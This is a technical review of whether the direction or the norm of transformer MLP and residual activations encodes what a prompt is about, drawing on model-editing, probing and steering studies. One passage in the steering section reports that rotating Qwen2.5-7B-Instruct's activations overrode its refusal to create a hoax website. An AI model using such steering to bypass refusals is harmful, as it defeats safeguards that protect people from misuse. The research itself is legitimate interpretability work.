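# Direction or norm: which part of a transformer's MLP activation identifies what a prompt is about

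## What an MLP activation is and how two of them are compared

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs on chosen prompts without retraining the whole model. People use it to correct errors and update facts that have changed since training. Some editors rewrite the model's weights. Others leave them unchanged and attach a small memory to one layer. For each correction, this memory stores a vector that the model produced while processing the corrected prompt, and a change to apply whenever a later prompt produces a similar enough vector. Which later prompts receive the change therefore depends on how similarity is measured and how much of it is required.

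Suppose someone has corrected a model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". A user later types "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", which asks for the same fact and should get the corrected answer. Another user types "The twin city of Portsmouth is", which shares almost every word with the corrected prompt but should get the same answer as before the correction. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that irrelevant prompts like the Portsmouth one often lie closer to the edited prompt than a true paraphrase does. Which prompt is closer can depend on the measure, because every vector has a direction and a length, and comparing direction alone can rank the two new prompts differently from a comparison that also counts length.

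### Where the activation sits

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. An attention block adds information from other positions, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. In its plain form, with bias terms left out, the MLP block works like this:

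x = γ(h)

k = σ(W_up x)

m = W_down k

Here h is the residual stream and γ is a normalisation step (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) that rescales it to a standard size. The matrix W_up maps the result into a wider space, typically four times as wide. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately; ReLU, for instance, sets negative entries to zero. The down-projection W_down maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, giving m, which the model adds to h. The MLP activation k is the output of σ and the input to W_down.

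Most recent open models use a gated block instead. Shazeer proposed the common version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. It has two matrices on the way in:

k = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down k

Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The MLP activation is again the vector that enters the down-projection, which in a gated block is the product, not the output of Swish alone. ReLU leaves no negative entries, so the angle between two activations from a ReLU block is at most 90 degrees. The entries of a SwiGLU activation can be negative, so the angle can be anything up to 180 degrees.

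Researchers also compare vectors from other points, such as the MLP output m or the residual stream h. A finding about one of these need not hold for k. The down-projection maps a wide vector to a narrower one and can move two distant activations close together.

### The down-projection as a key-value store

One argument for connecting k with facts starts with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* describes the plain block, FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V, as a lookup. Each row of K is a pattern detector. Its inner product with the input, passed through the nonlinearity f, gives a coefficient, and the block's output is the sum of the rows of V weighted by these coefficients. The MLP activation is the list of coefficients.

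To test this interpretation, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 such rows per layer and sampled ten rows from each layer. For each sampled row, they retrieved the 25 training passages that gave it the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every row. One row in layer 13, for example, responded to text ending in a range of times. Lower layers mostly picked up surface patterns such as a shared last word, while upper layers picked up topics. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's rows, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual row. The block's output therefore depends on the combination of coefficients, which is a reason to compare whole activations rather than single entries.

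Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole activation as the key. They first took 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject of each, so that GPT-2 XL tended to get the answer wrong. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of the subject, restoring an MLP contribution in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for an attention contribution. They concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and modelled the down-projection W as a linear associative memory, a matrix that maps each of many keys k approximately to its own value v.

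Their editor, ROME, adds a fact by changing W so that a chosen key kₑ maps to a new value vₑ, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible. (They average kₑ over several random prefixes, because the activation shifts with the preceding text.) It follows from their formula that the edited block's output on any other activation k moves by

(vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

where C is a matrix estimated from the activations of ordinary text. So ROME has no cut-off between match and non-match. Every activation receives some share of the edit, in proportion to a weighted inner product with kₑ, and doubling the length of k doubles its share.

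Geva and colleagues use "key" to mean a row of weights, while Meng and colleagues and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) use it to mean an activation. From here on, a key is an activation stored for an edited prompt, and a query is the activation of a new prompt.

Papers also disagree somewhat about what a key encodes. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) says that it encodes the entity. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which notes that the key-value view carries over to gated blocks, says that it encodes the subject together with the relation. What a key encodes must depend partly on where one reads the vector. *SUIT* reads it at the entity's last token, and in a model that attends only to earlier text, nothing after that token can affect it. In "Chrome was developed by", for example, the activation at the end of "Chrome" cannot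 depend on the words "was developed by".

Since the down-projection is linear, W(ck) = c(Wk) for any number c. Lengthening an activation without changing its direction therefore scales the block's whole contribution and leaves the mix of values unchanged. This describes only what the next matrix does with k, so experiments are needed to determine whether paraphrases of a fact share a direction, a length, both or neither.

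### Splitting distance into a norm part and an angular part

The norm of a vector a is its Euclidean length, ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²). Its direction is the unit-normalised vector a/‖a‖, which has norm 1. The cosine similarity of a and b is the inner product of their directions, cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where θ is the angle between them. It equals 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

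Euclidean distance mixes norm and direction, and a little algebra separates them. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

Subtracting 2‖a‖‖b‖ and adding it back turns this into

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term on the right side depends only on the difference in norm. The second is zero when the directions coincide and grows with the angle between them, but it also depends on the norms, so the same angle adds more distance between long vectors than between short ones.

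Take a stored key (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and three queries:

| Query | Norm | Cosine with key | Norm part | Angular part | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1.00 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 0.96 | 25 | 4 | 29 |

The nearest query to the key by Euclidean distance is (5, 0), which points 53 degrees away from it. By cosine similarity, (5, 0) is the worst match of the three and (6, 8) is a perfect match. If (6, 8) were the paraphrase and (5, 0) the unrelated prompt, an editor using Euclidean distance with any radius between 4.5 and 5 would accept the unrelated prompt and reject the paraphrase. If the roles were reversed, cosine similarity would rank the two prompts incorrectly.

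When both vectors have norm 1, the norm part is zero and the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ). Euclidean distance and cosine then rank all queries identically, and a cosine threshold of 0.85 is equivalent to a distance threshold of about 0.55. The choice that matters is therefore whether to normalise before comparing.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) uses the two special cases of the identity to compare changes in norm and direction that are the same size. Scaling a vector h by a factor α moves it a distance |1 − α|‖h‖, and rotating it by θ at constant norm moves it ‖h‖√(2(1 − cos θ)). Vardhan and Teja set the two distances equal and compare how much each change harms the model.

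### How GRACE matches a prompt to an edit

Most later work on this question builds on or challenges GRACE, an editor introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). GRACE wraps one layer of a frozen model and keeps a codebook for it. Each entry has a key (the vector that entered the layer on the edited prompt), a value (a vector to replace the layer's output) and a radius.

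For a generative model, GRACE takes the vector that enters the wrapped layer at the last token of the prompt and finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the value stored with that key replaces the layer's output at that token. Otherwise the layer computes its usual output. GRACE trains the value with 100 steps of gradient descent towards the corrected answer, keeping the model's weights fixed.

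Radii change only when a new correction arrives. For example, suppose a codebook has a single key of radius 1, and new entries also start with radius 1. If the corrected prompt lies 2.5 away from the key, beyond the sum of the two radii, GRACE adds a second entry. If it lies 1.6 away, the result depends on the corrected answer. When the answer is the same, GRACE keeps the one key and widens its radius. When it is different, GRACE adds the new key and sets both radii to 0.8, half the distance, so the two regions touch without overlapping. Rizwan and colleagues object that this shrinking can in effect delete earlier edits.

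Hartvigsen and colleagues give two versions of the widening rule. In their text, the radius expands to include the new prompt, which gives 1.6 here. In their pseudocode, it grows by the starting radius, which gives 2. A copy of the GRACE code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, implements the first version as its "coverage" setting.

The starting radius is the only setting specific to the method. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 for question answering and 1.0 for their two other tasks. Larger values extended edits to more unseen rephrasings but interfered more with unrelated inputs. In the question-answering test, 1,000 edits (five rephrasings each of 200 questions) needed only 137 keys. With fewer keys than questions, some keys must have covered several questions with the same answer, so an input can fall within a key's radius without being about the same fact.

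The distance identity implies that a fixed radius is stricter around a key with a larger norm. Around a key of norm 20, a radius of 1 admits only queries with a norm between 19 and 21 and an angle to the key below 3 degrees. Around a key of norm 2, the same radius admits norms from 1 to 3 and angles up to 30 degrees. These norms are only illustrative, but any GRACE radius depends on the key's norm in this way. The method does not require Euclidean distance. Hartvigsen and colleagues adopted it from related work and remark that changing it is trivial.

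A GRACE key is not always an MLP activation. Hartvigsen and colleagues wrapped the down-projection in their T5 and BERT experiments, so the key was k. In GPT2-XL they wrapped the block's first matrix, so the key was the normalised residual stream.

### How researchers score an editor

Three measures have become standard for evaluating model edits, and *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions. Reliability is accuracy on the edited prompts, generalisation is accuracy on their paraphrases, and locality is the rate at which outputs on unrelated prompts remain unchanged after the edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still uses these measures.

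In *HoReN*, a paper on a newer codebook editor, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) compute reliability, generalisation and locality token by token. Reliability and generalisation are each the share of the target answer's tokens that the edited model reproduces, averaged over all edits. Locality is the share of output tokens on which the edited and original models agree, so a wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged counts as a success.

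In a codebook editor, the matching rule trades off generalisation against locality. Locality is perfect if no query ever matches, but paraphrases then keep their old answers. A rule that matches every query also applies edits to unrelated prompts. A summary score can hide such a failure. When reliability and locality are 1 and generalisation is 0, the plain average that Rizwan and colleagues use is 0.67, while the geometric mean that Fang and colleagues use is 0.

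Numbers from different papers need to be compared carefully because the measures and test prompts differ. Meng and colleagues call their measures efficacy, paraphrase and specificity, and on the question-answering dataset zsRE their specificity is accuracy on an unrelated fact, not agreement with the original model. The choice of unrelated prompts matters even more. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the unrelated prompts in the CounterFact dataset resemble the edits in both wording and meaning, while those in zsRE resemble them in neither. A locality near 1 on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an editor can distinguish similar prompts about different subjects, such as Pittsburgh and Portsmouth.

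### Three positions

Fang and colleagues argue that the direction of an MLP activation identifies the fact, while its norm mostly reflects how strongly a particular prompt activates the block, so an editor should normalise activations before comparing them. Vardhan and Teja argue, using evidence from the residual stream, that the norm has its own effect, above all on grammatical judgements such as subject–verb agreement. Rizwan and colleagues, who study the MLP output, argue that similarity in the model's own vector space mostly reflects shared wording, so an editor should first learn a projection that brings paraphrases together and separates prompts that have similar wording but different meanings.

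## Whether concepts can be read from direction alone

If the direction of an activation identifies what a prompt is about, a classifier that receives only the direction should do as well as one that receives the whole vector, and one that receives only the norm should do no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues make their claim about individual facts, but other researchers have run this test on broader concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness. They train probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers, to predict a property of the text from the model's internal vectors. A probe's accuracy indicates how accessible the property is in those vectors, but not whether the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. Researchers therefore also change the vectors and measure the effect on the output.

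### Probes with and without the norm

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) probed the residual streams of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets with two classes each: true and false answers (TruthfulQA), positive and negative film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), and toxic and non-toxic online comments (CivilComments). For every model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw state h, one on the unit-normalised state h/‖h‖, and one on the norm ‖h‖ alone. Each cell below gives the three accuracies in that order, in percent.

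| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
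| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |

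Normalising never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 points. It lowered accuracy in 13 of the 28 cases, raised it in 10 and made no difference in 5, for an average loss of 0.04 points. Accuracy from the norm alone ranged from 45.2% to 57.9%, averaging 51.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The close match between raw and normalised probes is partly to be expected. A linear probe chooses the positive class when w·h + b > 0. Dividing by the norm gives w·(h/‖h‖) + b/‖h‖ > 0, so the norm can affect the decision only through the offset b. In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm at the last prompt token varies little between prompts, which makes b/‖h‖ almost constant, so the two probes were almost certain to agree. Gemma is the harder test because its norms vary several times as much. It too shows no gap above 0.9 points, although the probes worked worst on this model.

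The norm-only probe is therefore the more informative half of the experiment, though it has a limitation too. A linear probe with a single number as input can only set a cut-off, so it would miss a concept whose examples had some very large norms and some very small ones. The probe did best on TruthfulQA, where it scored above 50% in all seven models and averaged 54%. That could be a very weak trace of truthfulness in the norm. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) compared the average norms of true and false TruthfulQA answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found differences below 1% at every layer.

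### Steering by rotation

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors while it generates text. The usual method first finds a direction for a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva, for instance, took the difference between the average states for 256 positive and 256 negative examples and rescaled it to a unit vector s. The method then replaces each state x with x + αs, where α sets the strength. If x has norm r and cosine c with s, the new squared norm is r² + 2αrc + α². A fixed α therefore changes both direction and norm by amounts that depend on the state.

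Some newer methods change only the direction. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate the state within a fixed plane. To control refusals, they used a plane with one axis along the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to create a hoax website when they rotated its state to 20 degrees, but began to write one at 200 degrees.

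Vu and Nguyen justify rotation by pointing to RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream before every attention and MLP block. Doubling the stream's norm leaves the next block's input unchanged, so they conclude that direction is the basic unit of representation. This is a good argument about what a single block receives, but the norm still matters when the block adds its output back to the stream, because the same output turns a long vector less than a short one.

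You and colleagues rotate the state along the shortest arc towards a truthful direction and then restore its original norm. If θ is the angle between the unit-normalised state u and the truthful direction s, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, the new direction is

[sin((1 − t)θ) u + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

This method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test from 34.2% to 50.0%, while the best competing method reached 38.5%. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026), a norm-preserving rotation also handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive update.

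Results like these do not show that preserving the norm causes the improvement, because You et al., for example, also adjust the amount of rotation for each token. Aparin and Gaintseva compared ordinary addition with a version that restores the original norm afterwards, and the two performed almost identically. They also compared the renormalised version with one that rotates every state by a fixed angle. Both preserve the norm, but at high strength the fixed rotation did much more damage to the model's general language ability. How the change in angle is distributed across tokens seems to matter more here than whether the norm stays the same.

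### Changing the norm while holding the angle fixed

To vary the two parts separately, Aparin and Gaintseva write a state as a norm r and a unit direction u. They then split u into a part along the concept direction s and a remainder along a unit vector v, at right angles to s. The cosine c between u and s is the state's concept score. Their steered state is

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where γ is the target concept score and β multiplies the norm. For every β above zero, y has exactly the cosine γ with s.

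For a state (3, 4) and a concept direction (1, 0), the norm is 5, the concept score is 0.6 and v is (0, 1). A target of γ = 0.8 with β = 1 gives (4, 3), which still has norm 5. With β = 1.2, the result is (4.8, 3.6), which has norm 6 and the same direction as (4, 3).

They applied this formula to every token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model. The task scores were accuracy on TruthfulQA, the share of positive continuations on the two sentiment datasets, and the share of non-toxic continuations on CivilComments. They measured general language ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probability to the words that come next. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and task scores as changes in percentage points, both averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the gap between the best and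 worst task scores across the four values of β they tried (0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2).

| γ | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 | Task spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 | 2.49 |

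At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs. The task scores moved by at most 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept while the norm controls stability. If the norm carried the concept, changing it by a fifth should have changed how positive or toxic the text was, even with the angle fixed. Instead, it mainly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. The norm can therefore matter to the computation without indicating which concept is present.

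It is less clear why a larger norm should help. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed norm leaves too little room for everything else the state must represent. The formula partly supports this. For a state that starts at right angles to s, steering to γ = 0.7 shrinks the remainder to 71% of its original length, and β = 1.2 brings it back to 86%. But β lengthens the concept part by the same factor, so the remainder's share of the vector does not grow. The next block also normalises its input, which removes the effect of β. The norm can therefore matter only when later blocks add their outputs to the state, because the same output changes the direction of a longer state less. That would explain an effect on fluency without any extra room in the vector, but the experiment tests neither explanation.

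At γ = 0.7, a perplexity 83.5 times the normal level still means a badly damaged model, and the task gains are smaller than at γ = 0.5. The 2.5-point spread there is not negligible, because the gain roughly doubles, from 2.34 points at β = 0.9 to 4.83 at β = 1.2. Some of this increase may reflect better fluency, since garbled text is hard to score as positive. At γ = 0.3, where steering already brings most of its benefit, the norm makes almost no difference to perplexity or task gains.

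The changes in angle were also much larger than the changes in norm. Rotating a state from a right angle with s to γ = 0.7 moves it by about 0.76 times its norm, while scaling it by β = 1.2 moves it by only 0.2 times its norm. A small response to such a small change in norm is weak evidence that the norm is irrelevant.

### A wider range of norms

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, varied the norm much more. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks, both to reason step by step and to answer directly. They then copied states from the step-by-step run, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt. For each question, they averaged the states that made the model answer correctly, subtracted half the average of those that did not, and used the result as a target direction.

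Rotating the direct prompt's state onto this target, with its norm unchanged, raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% on Llama and from 52% to 86% on Qwen. Rotating it only a quarter of the way gave 54% and 56%. In a separate test, Mehrafarin and Konstas replaced the state with the target vector scaled to different norms. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% from half to four times the target's norm. It fell to 70% on Llama and 60% on Qwen at a quarter of the norm, which they attribute to the inserted vector being too small to have its full effect.

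This supports a view about individual facts more strongly than the sentiment probes do, because the useful direction was specific to each question. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the benefit disappeared, even on the questions included in the average. They needed the correct answers to build the directions, so the experiment shows what a direction can carry but not what a model's state normally contains. They also intervened late in the network, where few blocks remain to add to the residual stream.

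*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a related contrast in the residual stream, where rotating one large component disrupted the output far more than shrinking it did. Vardhan and Teja argue that grammar may be an exception to this pattern.

### From two classes to thousands of facts

All these experiments used vectors from the residual stream or its normalised copy, not from inside the MLP block. The argument from RMSNorm does not apply to MLP activations, because they are not normalised before the down-projection and their norm still scales the block's output. A model could therefore use this norm in a way that it could not use the norm of a vector entering RMSNorm. Only measurements on MLP activations can show whether it does.

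The task is also much easier for a probe than for a codebook editor. A probe learns from many labelled examples which entries of the vector separate two classes, and it can ignore the rest. An editor may have only one stored key for a fact and must distinguish it from thousands of others, and plain cosine similarity compares whole vectors. Two activations can therefore have a cosine close to 1 even when a probe easily separates them.

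*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a construction in which many different features have vectors with similar directions. It adds the same common vector to each feature's individual vector. Suppose the individual vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the common vector has length 3 and is at right angles to all of them. Any two of the sums then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A linear probe that ignores the common vector can still separate them perfectly, while a cosine threshold of 0.85 would treat them all as the same.

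Real activations show some of this crowding. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, the averaged successful states of two different questions from the same task had a mean cosine of 0.83 in Llama and 0.90 in Qwen. Averaging over many tokens probably raises these figures, because it removes much of what is particular to each token. The successful and unsuccessful averages for a single question were even closer, at 0.89 and 0.94, yet Llama's accuracy was 80% with one as the target and 9% with the other. Small angles can have a large effect on the model's behavior, so a threshold that suits one layer or model may be far too loose for another.

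None of these experiments tested whether paraphrases share a direction, either. Direction encodes much more than the concept under study. In a small follow-up test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the concept score fixed and rotated the rest of the state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and perplexity rose by about 22%. Normalising a state of Llama 3.1 8B removes only one degree of freedom from a vector with 4,096 entries, so the comparison still includes whatever the other 4,095 encode about wording, position or grammar. "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" and "The twin city of Portsmouth is" could therefore still point in nearly the same direction.

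## The case that norm carries information of its own

Because the down-projection is linear, doubling the MLP activation k doubles what the block writes to the residual stream. The norm of k therefore determines how large that write is relative to the rest of the stream.

### Norm as write strength

Suppose the residual stream has norm 10 and an MLP block adds a contribution of norm 2 at right angles to it. The stream turns by about 11 degrees. If k were twice as long, the contribution would have norm 4 and the stream would turn by about 22 degrees. The next block normalises the stream before reading it, but normalisation leaves this turn intact. A difference in norm inside one MLP block therefore reaches later blocks as a difference in direction. (Some models also add a fixed bias to the block's output, as in the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse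 Autoencoders*, and this bias does not double with k.)

The effect on the model's predictions can be large. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) treats the block's output as a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by one entry of k. If one applies the model's output matrix directly to the stream, each term multiplies each token's probability by a factor, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The factor is exponential in the entry of k, so doubling the entry squares the factor, for example from three to nine.

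The effect of a write of a given size also depends on the layer. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the norm of the residual stream across many prompts. In GPT2-XL, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. A contribution that turned the stream by 11 degrees at layer 5 would turn it by little more than 2 degrees at layer 41. Heimersheim and Turner tentatively suggest that old content is hard to delete because each block receives only the normalised stream, which makes it difficult to subtract a vector of the right length. They think it is easier for the model to reduce the old content's share of the stream by writing new content at a larger size. The norm grew in most of the models they examined, but it fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

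The outputs of GPT2-XL's MLP blocks grew at the same rate as the residual stream, but none of the MLP weights did. The share of neurons with a positive input to the nonlinearity rose from layer 5 to about layer 20, which should increase the norm of k. This suggests that the norm of k keeps the MLP outputs in proportion to the stream. However, this is a difference between layers, and a model editor compares prompts at a single layer.

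Model editing itself provides evidence that the size of a write matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, studied editors that, like ROME, change the down-projection W so that a chosen activation k produces a new value v. In the simplest version of the update, each edit changes the size of the matrix according to

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

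New values tend to have larger norms than the ones they replace, so the norm of the matrix grows. This causes the editor to produce values with still larger norms in later edits, and after a few thousand edits the model often collapses. Liu and colleagues kept the direction of every new value but rescaled it to a fixed norm, typical of edits to the original model. Average editing success after long sequences of edits rose from 51.9% to 89.3%. The norm of the values therefore affected whether the model kept working, but it did not distinguish one fact from another, since the rescaled values all had the same norm and still produced different answers.

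### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

The most direct comparison of norm and direction comes from Vardhan and Teja, who applied their matched rotations and rescalings to the residual stream of a running model and measured the damage. Without matching, greater damage from a rotation might reflect only a greater distance, since rotating a vector by 30 degrees moves it about ten times as far as lengthening it by 5%. For a chosen displacement δ, the rescaling factor α and the angle θ are

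α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

If a state has norm 20, a displacement of 1 can change its norm by 5% or rotate it by 2.9 degrees. A displacement of 5 can change its norm by 25% or rotate it by 14.4 degrees.

Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and hidden states with typical norms of 15 to 25. They altered the hidden state at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15, choosing at random whether to lengthen or shorten it and in which direction to rotate it, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They measured loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. For grammar, they used 200 pairs of sentences from the BLiMP benchmark that differ in subject–verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model scored a point when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without alterations, its loss was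 4.107 and its accuracy was 89.5%.

| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Accuracy, rescaled | Accuracy, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. Rescaling had the larger effect on agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points at a displacement of 5, compared with 1.6 points for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that a vector's direction and norm have partly different functions, with direction mattering most for predicting the next token and norm for grammatical judgements.

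The two headline figures come from different displacements. The agreement figures were measured at a displacement of 5, where rotation raises loss only 5.4 times as much as rescaling. It is still strange that the rotated model picks the grammatical sentence almost as often as before, when its perplexity is 43 times its normal level. The agreement test requires only the right ranking of two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally does not affect the score. For the same reason, the test is fair only if both sentences in a pair received the same random change. Otherwise, chance differences between them would count as grammatical errors.

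The results for the largest displacements are also hard to interpret. Shortening a state by more than its norm reverses its direction, so at a displacement of 20, shortening any state with a norm below 20 changes its direction as well as its norm. The rotated and rescaled states are displaced by the same amount only at the first altered layer. With a displacement of 5, the rotated states ended up 123.8 away from their normal values at the final layer, compared with 38.9 for the rescaled ones.

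### How the damage spreads

Vardhan and Teja next investigated how each kind of change raises the loss. They ran the model normally and saved the outputs of its attention blocks, then ran it again with altered states but inserted the saved outputs. This removed 28.4% of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2% of the extra loss from rescaling. Restoring the outputs of LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15 instead removed 13.7% for rotation and 29.9% for rescaling. They infer that changes in direction do much of their damage by disrupting which tokens attend to which, while changes in norm act partly through LayerNorm.

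The percentages are of very different totals. Rotation had added about 3.6 to the loss and rescaling 0.68, so the LayerNorm repair lowered the loss by 0.49 after rotation and by 0.20 after rescaling. Both repairs were measured by loss, so they don't show how rescaling harms agreement.

LayerNorm normalises a rescaled state before the next block reads it, so the disturbance begins only when that block adds its normal-sized output to the rescaled stream. If the stream is 25% too short, everything that earlier layers wrote counts for less relative to the new output, and the sum points in a slightly different direction. Repairing LayerNorm gives every attention and MLP block in layers 8 to 15 its normal input, so the remaining 70% of the rescaling damage must reach the later layers along the residual stream itself. All of this fits the account of norm as write strength without requiring any block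 to read information from the norm.

The experiment also gives little evidence about what the norm of an MLP activation, k, does. Rescaling the stream leaves k almost unchanged at that layer, because the norm of k depends on the direction of the normalised stream and on the block's weights. Testing the effect of the norm would require rescaling k itself.

### Two failed replications

In the larger Pythia-1.4B, rotation again increased loss more than rescaling did, by a factor of 56.8 at a displacement of 2. Attention repair again recovered more after rotation (23.8%) than after rescaling (2.0%). The results differed outside the Pythia family.

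The loss result replicated in OPT-1.3B, with a factor of 32.7 at a displacement of 2. But attention repair recovered more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%), the reverse of the pattern in Pythia. The proposed link between direction and attention therefore does not hold in OPT-1.3B, even though that model also uses LayerNorm.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the loss result reversed, with rescaling causing about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the normalisation type is the cause and describe their findings as specific to certain model families. This is a serious restriction for editing, because the Llama and Qwen models on which researchers now test codebook editors also use RMSNorm. The agreement result, the main evidence that norm has a special function, comes from Pythia-410M.

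RMSNorm is not an obvious explanation for the reversal, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm both discard the length of their input and differ only in whether they subtract the mean. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that direction matters far more than scale in models with either one. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in its gated MLP blocks and its training data. Its hidden states may also be shorter, which could explain the reversal. A displacement of 2 is a small change to a vector of norm 20. Shortening a vector of norm 2.1 by 2 would almost erase it, while a rotation that displaced it by the same amount would turn it by 57 degrees. Measuring displacement as a fraction of each state's norm would test this explanation.

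### What a norm encodes and what it does

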